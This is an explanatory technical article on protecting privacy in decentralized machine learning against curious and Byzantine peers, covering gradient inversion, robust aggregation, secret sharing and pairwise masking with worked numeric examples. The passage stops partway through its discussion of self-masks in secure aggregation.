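# Secret Sharing and Private Keys in Decentralized Learning under Byzantine Attack, and Their Dependence on Secure Links

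## Decentralized training and its attackers

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not want to hand over. The participants, or peers, send each other updates directly, without a central server. An update is a list of numbers, either the parameters of a peer's current model or a gradient, which records how the model's error on the peer's data would change with each parameter. Hospitals might train a diagnostic model this way without sending out patient records.

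In decentralized training, updates can reveal the data behind them, and a malicious peer can send false updates that spoil the model. Two cryptographic techniques help protect the data. Secret sharing splits an update into pieces that reveal nothing about it unless enough of them are combined. Private keys let two peers agree on random numbers that hide their updates and later cancel out. Both techniques make it harder to spot a false update, and both depend on the links between peers, which an outsider may be able to read, alter or block.

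### One training round

Most systems follow some version of decentralized stochastic gradient descent. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, describe a widely used form in which all peers start from the same parameters and repeat three steps. For peer $v$ in round $t$ they are:

1. Local step. The peer draws a small random batch $\xi$ of its own data, computes the gradient of its error $L$, and moves its parameters a little way against it: $\Theta_v^{t+1/2} = \Theta_v^t - \eta \nabla L(\xi, \Theta_v^t)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move.
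2. Exchange. The peer sends $\Theta_v^{t+1/2}$, its update, to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Averaging. The peer's new model is the plain average over its neighbourhood $N(v)$, which includes the peer itself: $\Theta_v^{t+1} = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \Theta_u^{t+1/2}$.

In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) write the exchange and averaging as $X^{t+1} = W X^{t+1/2}$. Each row of $X$ is one peer's model. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to peer $j$'s update, and is zero if they have no link. Where links run both ways, designers usually choose $W$ so that every row and column sums to one and repeated mixing pulls all the models towards their common average.

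The models take time to agree because information moves one hop per round. In Pasquini and colleagues' example of five peers in a chain, the fifth peer's update takes four rounds of averaging to reach the first and arrives with weight 1/54, while the second peer's update arrives with weight 1/2. Until the models agree, each one mostly reflects the data of its owner and near neighbours.

Federated learning is better known than decentralized learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes it as a way for many devices or organisations to train a shared model while the raw data stay where they are. In FedAvg, the basic federated algorithm, participants train locally and send their results to a coordinating server, which averages them and sends back one global model. If every peer in a decentralized network is linked to every other, and each takes a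 single local step per round, the two methods compute the same result. However, peers in a decentralized network see each of their neighbours' updates. In federated learning, the server sees every individual update and participants see only the average.

### Three attackers

An honest-but-curious peer follows the protocol and sends correct updates, so other peers can't detect it from its messages. It tries to infer other peers' data from its neighbours' updates and whatever its accomplices pass on.

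An eavesdropper is an outsider who reads messages on the links but takes no part in training. How much it can read depends on encryption, and some designs deliberately leave messages unencrypted. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) assumes open channels after an initial set-up phase, on the ground that encrypting every message of an iterative algorithm requires too much communication.

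A Byzantine peer is an insider that may do anything, including sending arbitrary updates, sending different updates to different neighbours, staying silent, and coordinating with other Byzantine peers. The honest peers do not know which peers are Byzantine. Analyses often give a Byzantine peer more knowledge than a real attacker would have. In *Decentralized Nonconvex Robust Optimization over Unsafe Multiagent Systems* (2024), for instance, Byzantine peers have full knowledge of the network.

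One attacker can play all of these roles. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) treat every peer as possibly curious and some as Byzantine too. They point out that if all the curious peers collude, they know as much as an eavesdropper on every link. Their defence adds noise to an update before it leaves its owner, so it works the same way against colluding peers as against an eavesdropper. In *GISKARD*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) assume that corrupt peers can pool their shares to uncover secrets while submitting poisoned updates to the same training run. Whoever controls such a peer could also tap other peers' links.

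### What an update gives away

The basic attack on privacy is gradient inversion. The attacker knows the model and has seen a gradient that came from a private batch $B^*$. It starts from a random batch $B$ and adjusts it until $B$ would produce the same gradient. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives the problem as

$$\arg\min_B \; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla L(B), \nabla L(B^*)\big),$$

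where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two gradients. The method suits images, since pixels vary smoothly. Text is harder, and averaging over many participants seemed to put exact text out of reach.

It no longer does. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered whole sentences from FedAvg averages. Their attacker is an ordinary honest-but-curious participant, with no access to the server. It receives the global model before and after a round, so it can work out the average gradient, and it subtracts its own contribution to leave the average of everyone else's. From there the attack goes round a loop:

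- It finds which tokens (words or word pieces) occurred in the others' data. In many models only those tokens have non-zero rows in the gradient of the input layer.
- It assembles candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient of the output layer and by how fluent the model finds each candidate.
- It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, and keeps the candidate only if that gradient appears in the average at one consistent scale.
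- It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed and starts again on the cleaner remainder.

In one experiment, four participants each trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on 32 short excerpts from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 excerpts word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and seven more passes found the other 49. Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences from averages that held up to four times as many tokens as the model's internal vectors have dimensions. Earlier attacks had recovered no sentences word for word in that range.

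The attack has limits. Recovery drops to a little over 40% at 512 sentences and approaches zero for much larger averages. It also falls sharply once sequences reach 96 tokens. The full method needs a parallel-residual architecture. On GPT-2, which lacks one, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients stopped exact recovery at every level tried, while clipping them made no difference. Even so, the result shows that averaging over a handful of participants is not enough protection.

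That attacker saw only an average, whereas a peer in a decentralized network receives each neighbour's update separately. The update is a model, so to extract the gradient, an attacking peer must know the model that the neighbour started the round with. Pasquini and colleagues found three situations in which the attacker can extract the gradient. In the first round, all peers start from the same parameters. Near the end, when the models have converged, the attacker's own model is close enough to use instead. In between, the attacker can repeat the victim's averaging if its neighbours include all of the victim's neighbours. Given the gradient, it reconstructs images as well as a curious federated server could. They conclude that any sufficiently well-connected peer can acquire the powers of a server, and that decentralization adds no privacy and tends to reduce it.

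Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, disagree because this comparison assumes an uncompromised server, when the lack of a trusted server is a main reason to decentralize. A curious peer learns less than a curious server. The server sees all the gradients, while the peer sees only its neighbours', so in a network of $n$ peers and $m$ links the average leak to a peer is $2m/(n(n-1))$ of the leak to the server. This calculation probably understates the leak to peers, since it counts only what neighbours send directly. The attacks in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) also reconstruct data from peers with no link to the attacker. Yu and colleagues still describe the literature as divided. Much of the dispute is about whom one would otherwise have to trust. Neither side holds that a peer can safely send its updates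 in the clear.

### Limiting false updates

Plain averaging does not protect against a Byzantine peer. Suppose five peers would send 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for one parameter if all were honest. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last peer is Byzantine and sends 1000 instead of 8, the mean rises to 203.4 while the median stays at 5.

An attacker who knows the other four values can make the mean equal any target $T$. Those values add up to 17, so it sends $5T - 17$. Pasquini and colleagues do this for every parameter at once and call it the state-override attack. It needs the same overlap of neighbours as before, and it works best if the attacker sends last. They also use it to recover the victim's training data. In one round the attacker overwrites the victim's model with parameters designed to make gradients retain the data in their batch. In the next it receives the victim's update, subtracts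 the parameters it planted, and inverts the gradient.

Robust aggregation rules replace the mean with a value that a bounded number of false updates cannot move far. The table shows the common rules applied to the updates 2, 4, 5, 6 and 1000, with $f = 1$ Byzantine peer among $n = 5$.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds all values and divides by $n$ | 203.4 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 5 |
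| Trimmed mean | Drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 5 |
| Krum | Picks the one update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included | 4 |
| Clipping | Shortens each update's difference from the peer's own to at most $\tau$, then averages | 4.8, for the peer holding 4 with $\tau = 3$ |

Clipping multiplies a difference $z$ by $\min\{1, \tau/\|z\|\}$, so small disagreements pass unchanged and large ones keep their direction but lose their length.

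The usual yardstick for such rules comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, for $f < n/2$, if for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. In words: whichever $n-f$ updates are the honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average is at most $\kappa$ times their variance. The condition covers every possible group because nobody knows which peers are honest.

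In the example, the honest values 2, 4, 5 and 6 have mean 4.25 and variance 2.19. The median differs from that mean by 0.75, so its squared error is about a quarter of the variance. The plain mean's squared error is about 18,000 times the variance, and the attacker can make it arbitrarily large, so no finite $\kappa$ works for the plain mean.

No rule can bring $\kappa$ down to zero. Suppose five peers send the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and one peer is Byzantine. If the four zeros are honest, their variance is zero and the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest values could also be three of the zeros and the 1, with mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. An output of 0 then has squared error 1/16, a third of the variance. The same argument shows that in general $\kappa \ge f/(n-2f)$, which grows without limit as the Byzantine share nears one half. For five peers with one Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues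 prove values of about 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the median and 8 for Krum. Of these three, only the trimmed mean's value shrinks towards zero as the Byzantine share does.

Allouah and colleagues wrote the definition for a server that receives all $n$ updates. In a decentralized network, each peer applies a rule to its own neighbourhood, so the relevant number is how many Byzantine peers are in that neighbourhood. Variance still matters, because honest peers with very different data send widely scattered updates, and a false update can go unnoticed among them.

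### Why hiding and checking conflict

Privacy noise adds to that scatter. The standard guarantee for noise is differential privacy, which limits how much an output can depend on any one contribution. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contribution and any set $A$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta.$$

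With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding or removing a contribution changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. A contribution is one data record at the record level, and all the data one peer holds at the stricter user level.

If each peer adds the noise to its own update before sending it, the honest variance on the right-hand side of the robustness inequality increases, which weakens the guarantee. Ye and colleagues proved that such noise worsens the learning error that Byzantine peers cause. Adding noise only to the combined result does less harm, but the peers then need another way to keep individual updates secret until they have combined them.

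Peers can easily use cryptography to compute the mean of their updates without revealing them, because a mean needs only the sum. Robust rules compare individual updates, which privacy methods are designed to hide. A median depends on the order of the values, and Krum needs the distances between updates. Touat and colleagues note that sorting and comparing encrypted values are known to require heavy computation.

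## Hiding updates with secret sharing

In secret sharing, each peer splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to each of the others. Each peer then reveals only the sum of the shares it holds, and these sums are enough to work out the sum of the updates. The peers repeat this for every parameter in the update, and there may be millions.

### Additive sharing

Suppose peers A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 8 and 3 and want the total. They do all arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 100 becomes 3 and −7 becomes 90. To share its 5, A picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to 5. It keeps 40 and sends 71 to B and 88 to C. B and C do the same with their own numbers. Each peer then adds up the shares it holds and announces the result.

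| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's number | 40 | 71 | 88 | 5 |
| Shares of B's number | 20 | 33 | 52 | 8 |
| Shares of C's number | 61 | 14 | 25 | 3 |
| Announced total | 24 | 21 | 68 | 16 |

The three announcements add up to 16, the correct total.

B now knows the shares it received, 71 and 14, and the announcements, 24 and 68. It can subtract its own 8 from the total of 16 and conclude that A and C hold 8 between them, but it can't tell how much each holds. If A had held 6 and C had held 2, A might have kept 41 instead of 40, and C might have sent A 60 instead of 61. B would have seen the same numbers. Every other split fits equally well, because A and C drew their shares uniformly from the range 0 to 96.

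B and C can still work together to subtract their own numbers, 8 and 3, from the total of 16 and get A's number. No method that reveals the total can prevent this. The total alone can also reveal data. Shrikanth and colleagues, for example, extracted whole sentences from averages. Secret sharing also needs private links, because an eavesdropper on all of them could work out every peer's number.

Within those limits, additive sharing tolerates as much collusion as any method can, because all the peers but one can pool their shares of a secret and still learn nothing from them. *CrypTen* (2021), which describes a software library for machine learning on shares, proves this level of protection against parties that follow the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses additive sharing in SecureDL,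 a protocol built for networks where most peers may be dishonest.

Splitting takes almost no computing time. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) reports 0.53 milliseconds per client per round, or 0.09% of the client's computing time, in a federated system where clients split their gradients among several servers. Splitting adds more to network traffic, because a client that makes $m$ shares sends $m$ times as many numbers.

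### Shamir's scheme

Additive sharing requires every share to recover the secret. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) found a way to recover it from only some of the shares. In his scheme, the secret is the value of a random polynomial at $x=0$, and the shares are its values at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and so on.

To share its value 5 among four peers so that any two can recover it, A picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line $f(x) = 5 + 3x$ modulo 97. The shares are $f(1)=8$, $f(2)=11$, $f(3)=14$ and $f(4)=17$.

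A peer that holds only the share 8 learns nothing about the secret. For every possible secret $s$, exactly one line equals $s$ at $x=0$ and 8 at $x=1$, and its slope is $8-s$. If the secret were 50, the slope would be 55, because 50 + 55 = 105, which is 8 modulo 97. A chose the slope uniformly at random, so all 97 lines are equally likely, and the share does not make any secret more likely than another.

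Two shares are enough, because two points determine a line. From 11 at $x=2$ and 17 at $x=4$, the slope is 6/2 = 3, and going back two steps from 11 gives 5. For a polynomial of any degree, the peers use Lagrange interpolation, which recovers the secret as a weighted sum of the shares $y_i$ at points $x_i$:

$$s = \sum_i y_i \prod_{j \ne i} \frac{x_j}{x_j - x_i} \mod p.$$

With the shares at 1 and 3, this gives 8 × 3/2 − 14 × 1/2 = 5. The modulus $p$ must be a prime larger than both the secret and the number of shares, so that these divisions always have an exact answer.

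A polynomial of degree $t$ gives a threshold of $t$, meaning that any $t$ shares reveal nothing about the secret and any $t+1$ recover it. Many papers, including Shamir's, instead define the threshold as the number of shares that suffice to recover the secret, $k = t+1$, and call the scheme "$k$-out-of-$n$".

Peers can add Shamir shares as easily as additive ones, because the sum of two lines is another line. Suppose B shares its 8 with the line $8+10x$ and C shares its 3 with $3+20x$. A fourth peer, D, holds shares but has no number of its own. Adding the three lines gives $16 + 33x$. Each peer adds the three shares it holds and announces the sum, which is 49 for A, 82 for B, 18 for C and 51 for D. Any two of these sums are enough to recover the total, 16.

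### Multiplying hidden numbers

Robust aggregation rules such as Krum need multiplication as well as addition. Peers can't multiply two additively shared numbers on their own. The product of A's 5 and B's 8 is (40 + 71 + 88) × (20 + 33 + 52), which includes terms such as 40 × 33. A holds the 40 and B holds the 33, so neither can compute that term alone.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple: random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, which the peers hold as shares before the computation starts. To multiply $x$ by $y$, as *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) sets out, the peers subtract their shares of $a$ from their shares of $x$, and likewise $b$ from $y$. They then reveal the two differences, $\delta = x-a$ and $\epsilon = y-b$. These show nothing about $x$ and $y$, because $a$ and $b$ are random and still hidden. The product follows from

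$$xy = (a+\delta)(b+\epsilon) = c + \delta b + \epsilon a + \delta\epsilon.$$

Every term is now either a public number or a public number times a shared one, so each peer can compute its own share of the result. Here are the shares for $x=5$ and $y=8$ with the triple 12, 30 and 69, where 69 is 12 × 30 modulo 97. The peers reveal $\delta = 90$ and $\epsilon = 75$.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $xy$ |
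|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share | 40 | 20 | 50 | 7 | 11 | 83 |
| B's share | 71 | 33 | 9 | 90 | 25 | 70 |
| C's share | 88 | 52 | 50 | 30 | 33 | 81 |
| Sum modulo 97 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 69 | 40 |

Only one peer, here A, adds the public term $\delta\epsilon$, because the result would contain it three times if all three did. With Shamir shares, every peer adds it, because adding a constant to a polynomial adds that constant to each of its values.

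As *LoByITFL* (2024) notes, peers can use each triple only once. If they used the same $a$ to hide both $x$ and $x'$, anyone could subtract the two revealed differences and learn $x - x'$.

Someone must also create the triples. In *Privacy-preserving Logistic Regression with Secret Sharing* (2021), a trusted initializer hands them out and takes no further part, so it never sees the inputs. It must be trusted because it knows $a$, and would learn $x$ if it later saw $x-a$. CrypTen also relies on a trusted party, which decentralized learning aims to avoid. Peers can instead generate triples among themselves with further cryptography, but this takes more computation and communication.

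Comparisons, which a median needs, are harder to compute on shares than products. To compare two numbers, the parties in CrypTen convert the difference into shares of its individual bits and then extract the sign bit. Running a speech recognition model on shares with the CrypTen library took roughly 300 to 1,000 times as long as with ordinary software, largely because of comparisons.

### Turning decimal weights into whole numbers

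Secret sharing works on whole numbers, but model weights are decimals, so CrypTen multiplies each weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, rounds it, and computes modulo $2^{64}$. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 8087, which decodes to about 0.123398. The rounding error is at most about 0.000008.

The same method works on a small scale with a multiplier of 10 and a modulus of 97. Weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 become 5, 8 and 3. To allow for negative weights, the peers read 0 to 48 as positive and 49 to 96 as negative, so 92 means −0.5. A sum of positive weights overflows if it exceeds 48. For example, three weights of 2.0 add up to 60, which the peers would read as −3.7. With CrypTen's settings, a sum would have to exceed about 140 trillion to overflow, which is unlikely when peers only add updates.

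Multiplication needs an extra step. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 came out as 40 in the table above, but at this scale 0.4 should be 4. The peers must therefore divide by 10 after each product, which is called truncation. As *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) explains, without truncation the fractional part doubles in length with each product and takes up the space needed for the whole part.

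Two parties can truncate without exchanging messages. Suppose they hold 40 as the shares 83 and 54, modulo 97. The first party divides 83 by 10 and gets 8. The second subtracts 97 from 54 to get −43, then divides by 10 and gets −4. Their results add up to 4, which is correct. But if the shares were 30 and 10, the first party would get 3, the second would turn 10 into −87 and get −8, and the sum would be −5. This is wrong because the method assumes that the shares add up to more than the modulus, and 30 and 10 add up to only 40.

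With a modulus of $2^{64}$, such failures are rare. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports that the error is usually at most one unit in the last place, with a small chance of a very large error. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with 16 fractional bits, truncating a product of size $|x|$ fails with probability about $|x| \cdot 2^{-31}$, and that a failure shifts the result by about four billion. With more than two parties, CrypTen adds communication rounds to prevent these errors.

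Rare failures matter when a computation includes millions of products. Xie and colleagues trained a small add-on to a language model entirely on shares held by two parties. Failures spoiled about 10% of training steps when inputs averaged 17 tokens, and half when they averaged 100. On one task, accuracy was 52.7%, near chance, when the model trained on the spoiled steps, and 65.7% when the protocol skipped them. The protocol detects a spoiled step by its huge gradient and multiplies the model update by a hidden zero. This cancels the step without revealing to either party which steps were skipped. Final accuracy was within 1.7 points of ordinary training on all four tasks.

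Very small numbers, those well below $2^{-16}$, also cause errors because they round to zero. Xie and colleagues found that this rounding caused an error of about 16% in the gradient. Multiplying by 256 during the calculation and dividing at the end reduced the error to about 0.5%.

Peers that train on their own data and use secret shares only to add their updates avoid truncation. If they also filter the hidden updates with a robust rule, they must compute products and comparisons on the shares, and these risks return.

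### When a peer drops out

Suppose C goes offline before it announces its 68. With additive sharing, the other two announcements add up to 45, but the total could still be anything, so A and B have to start the round again. Shamir noted that requiring every member's cooperation gives each member a veto. In decentralized learning, a Byzantine peer could use that veto in every round.

With the Shamir shares above, the peers can finish without C. Even if D disappears as well, A's 49 and B's 82 determine the line $16+33x$. The total still includes C's number, because C shared it before going offline. However, protection against collusion is weaker, since any two of the four peers can now pool their shares of A's number and recover it. In general, a threshold of $t$ among $n$ peers protects against $t$ colluders and allows $n-t-1$ peers to drop out, so a higher threshold tolerates fewer dropouts.

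The remaining peers must also agree on whose numbers they are adding. Suppose C's share reached A but not B. A would announce 49 as before, but B would announce 39. The line through those two points gives a total of 59, which is neither the sum with C (16) nor the sum without C (13). A server could settle who took part. Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2026) point out in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* that without a server, each peer sees only part of what happened, which makes failures harder to recover from.

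Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, derived the minimum communication a serverless method needs. They consider a two-round protocol in which at least $U$ peers remain to the end and a curious peer has up to $T$ accomplices. Perfect secrecy is possible only if $U > T+1$. Otherwise the curious peer and its accomplices are numerous enough to finish the computation by themselves, and they could do this for different sets of participants and subtract the results to isolate one update.

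When secrecy is possible, each peer must first send a message at least as long as its update, and then one at least $1/(U-T-1)$ times as long, where $U$ is the minimum number of peers that remain and $T$ is the maximum number of accomplices a curious peer has. If $U$ is seven and $T$ is three, the second message can be a third as long as the first. These lengths don't depend on the total number of peers. Li and colleagues achieve the minimum by having each peer add a mask, a random number, to every parameter of its update. The remaining peers then reveal just enough to remove the sum of the masks. The minimum lengths don't include the communication needed to distribute the keys that make this possible.

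### Three protocols and their costs

Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, built and timed three protocols that keep working when peers drop out. All three assume that peers are honest but curious, that most of them do not collude, and that every peer has a link to every other. The protocols differ mainly in how much the peers have to share.

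In PPDL-NV, each peer splits every parameter into Shamir shares, and the peers add them as described above. To save work, the protocol packs several parameters into one polynomial, each at a different point. Packing $k$ values requires $k-1$ more shares for recovery, so fewer peers can drop out.

PPDL-LWE shares much less. Each peer $i$ picks a short random vector $s_i$ and stretches it into a mask as long as its update $w_i$, using a public matrix $A$ and a little random noise $e_i$. It sends everyone the masked update

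$$h_i = w_i + A s_i + e_i.$$

The peers use Shamir sharing only to find the sum of the short vectors. They multiply this sum by $A$ and subtract the result from the sum of the masked updates, which leaves the sum of the updates plus the sum of the noise. The short vector needs about 710 entries regardless of model size. Unlike Shamir's scheme, this masking relies for its secrecy on the "learning with errors" assumption, that no practical computation can distinguish such masks from random numbers.

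In PPDL-PW, each pair of peers uses private keys to agree on a mask that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. Peers make Shamir shares only of their private keys. If a peer drops out after sending its masked update, the others rebuild its key and remove the masks that no longer cancel. In the federated version, however, a malicious server can falsely report that a peer has dropped out and use the rebuilt key to unmask that peer's update. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, describes the standard defence, a second mask for each peer.

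The table gives computing times for one round, and accuracy on the image collection CIFAR-10.

| | PPDL-NV | PPDL-LWE | PPDL-PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What peers share | Every parameter | A short vector | A private key |
| 10 peers, 50,000 parameters | 12.22 s | 0.16 s | 0.71 s |
| 1,000 peers, 50,000 parameters | 694.79 s | 16.43 s | 0.71 s (49.50 s with 30% dropout) |
| 1,000,000 parameters, 30% dropout | 983.88 s | 0.73 s | 11.25 s |
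| Accuracy with 50 peers (74.46% unprotected) | 73.98% | 62.12% | 73.90% |

Sharing every parameter is too slow for large models. PPDL-NV took 513 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 62 and 106 seconds for two methods based on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation directly on encrypted numbers. Ghavamipour and colleagues took the last two figures from another paper, so the comparison is rough. PPDL-LWE and PPDL-PW took less than a quarter of a second.

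PPDL-LWE is the fastest when many peers drop out, but its noise lowers accuracy by 12 points. The noise also provides differential privacy, with $\varepsilon = 11.31$ in this experiment. This formal guarantee is very weak, since one contribution may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 80,000. PPDL-PW keeps nearly all the accuracy and slows down only when peers drop out. Its constant 0.71 seconds is surprising because each peer has to generate a mask for every other peer, and according to Ghavamipour and colleagues' own analysis, that work grows with the size of the network.

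These times don't include the time needed to send messages over a slow network, since all the experiments ran on one computing cluster. Masking shortens the secret-sharing step, but each peer still sends a full-length masked update to every other peer. With 1,000 peers, a million parameters and eight bytes per parameter, each peer sends about 8 gigabytes per round.

### False numbers in a hidden sum

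None of these protocols checks whether an update is sensible. Suppose C shares 53 instead of 3 in the additive example. It can still send 61 to A and 14 to B, and keep 75 instead of 25. A and B receive the same shares as before and still announce 24 and 21, but C announces 21 instead of 68, so the total becomes 66 instead of 16. No share looks unusual, because every number from 0 to 96 is equally likely as a share of any secret.

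C can do better by announcing last. Once it has heard 24 and 21, it knows the total will be 45 plus whatever it announces, so it can choose any total. To do this to an unprotected average, an attacker has to know the sum of the other updates, and here the protocol provides that information.

Shamir sharing can help when a peer alters a share. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) uses spare shares to recover from missing and altered ones, which requires a lower threshold. But if C shares 53 correctly, all its shares lie on one line, so there is no error to correct.

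## Hiding updates with pairwise private keys

Masking hides an update without splitting it. As in PPDL-PW, one peer adds a mask to its update and another subtracts the same mask from its own, so the masks cancel in the sum. This only works if both peers have the same random numbers and nobody else knows them. Private keys let the peers generate these shared numbers by exchanging a few dozen public bytes.

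### What the keys are for

A private key is a secret number that one peer holds. The peer computes a public key from it and gives that public key to everyone. Two peers can combine their keys into a pairwise secret, a number that only they know, and derive the masks from it. Keys also let a peer encrypt a message, such as a share, so that only the intended receiver can read it. A peer can also sign a message with its private key, so that anyone with the public key can check who sent the message and whether it has been altered.

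Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, use a separate key pair for each of these jobs. They designed their protocol at Google for phones that send updates to a central server, and the serverless masking protocols adapt it. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) still uses this design, with each participant generating two new key pairs per round, one for masks and one for encrypting shares.

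### Agreeing on a secret in public

The usual method is Diffie-Hellman key agreement. A and B publicly agree on a prime, here 23, and a base, here 5. A picks the private key 6 and B picks 15.

1. A computes $5^6 \bmod 23 = 8$ and publishes 8.
2. B computes $5^{15} \bmod 23 = 19$ and publishes 19.
3. A raises B's public key to its own private key: $19^6 \bmod 23 = 2$.
4. B does the same with A's public key: $8^{15} \bmod 23 = 2$.

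Both get 2 because both have computed $5^{6 \times 15}$ and taken the remainder after dividing by 23. An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but to compute 2 it needs one of the private keys, so it must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 or 19. With such a small prime, it can try all 22 possibilities. Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype instead used P-256, a standard elliptic curve with roughly $2^{256}$ possible private keys. Its secrecy depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, that no practical computation can distinguish the common secret from a random number. A must also know that the 19 came from B, since an attacker that substitutes its own public key can impersonate B.

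### From a short secret to a long mask

The pairwise secret is a single number, but the mask must be as long as the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) begins with a version in which each pair exchanges full-length random masks over a secure link. This gives perfect secrecy, but each peer has to send every other peer as many numbers as the model has parameters before training can use any of them.

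In practice, A and B hash their shared secret into a short seed and feed the seed to a pseudorandom generator, which turns it into as many random-looking numbers as they need. This gives them identical masks without exchanging any more data. Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype used the AES cipher in counter mode, which means encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with the seed as the key. Each encryption produces 128 bits, enough for four 32-bit mask values, so a model with a million parameters takes 250,000 encryptions.

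As with Beaver triples, peers can use each mask only once, because subtracting two messages with the same mask would reveal exactly how the update had changed. Peers avoid reusing masks by using new key pairs in every round.

### How the masks cancel

Suppose A, B and C hold 5, 8 and 3 again and compute modulo 97. Stretching the secret that A and B share gives the mask 30 for this parameter. The mask is 70 for A and C, and 17 for B and C. In each pair, the peer whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

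| | A | B | C | Sum modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Mask of A and B | +30 | −30 | | 0 |
| Mask of A and C | +70 | | −70 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +17 | −17 | 0 |
| Message | 8 | 92 | 13 | 16 |

In general, peer $i$ with update $w_i$ sends

$$y_i = w_i + \sum_{j>i} G(s_{ij}) - \sum_{j<i} G(s_{ij}) \mod R,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the seed it shares with peer $j$ and $G$ is the generator.

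B knows two of the three masks, so it can subtract 30 from A's message and add 17 to C's. This leaves 75 and 30, which are A's and C's numbers still masked by 70. Adding them modulo 97 cancels the mask and tells B that A's and C's numbers total 8. B can't tell whether A holds 5 with a mask of 70 or 6 with a mask of 69. An eavesdropper who records all three messages learns only the total of all three numbers, 16, whereas unencrypted secret shares would reveal every peer's number.

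The modulus $R$ has to be larger than any possible sum, which makes the messages longer than the updates. With 1,024 participants and 16-bit values, each sum needs 26 bits. For a model of about a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each participant then transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The ten extra bits per value account for most of the 0.73 increase, and keys and shares account for about 0.11.

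### When a peer vanishes

Suppose C goes offline before it sends its message, 13. The messages from A and B add up to 100, or 3 modulo 97, although their private values add up to 13. The sum still includes the masks they share with C, 70 and 17, because C's message is not there to cancel them.

A and B could announce these two masks. But in a larger network, more peers might vanish during the recovery, and each disappearance would require another recovery, possibly until nobody is left. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having every peer make Shamir shares of its private mask key before anyone sends a masked update. If C vanishes, any $k$ remaining peers can rebuild its key, where $k$ is the number of shares needed. They combine the key with A's and B's public keys to regenerate the masks, 70 and 17. Subtracting their sum, 87, from 3 gives −84, which is 13 modulo 97.

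This creates a new danger, because C may only have been slow. If its message of 13 arrives after the others have rebuilt its key, whoever receives it can add 87 and recover C's update, 3, even if the server never lied.

The standard defence, a second mask, comes from a seed that each peer generates alone and also splits into Shamir shares. Say these self-masks are 20 for A, 61 for B and 44 for C. The messages become 28, 56 and 57, which add up to 44 modulo 97. What happens next depends on who has sent a message:

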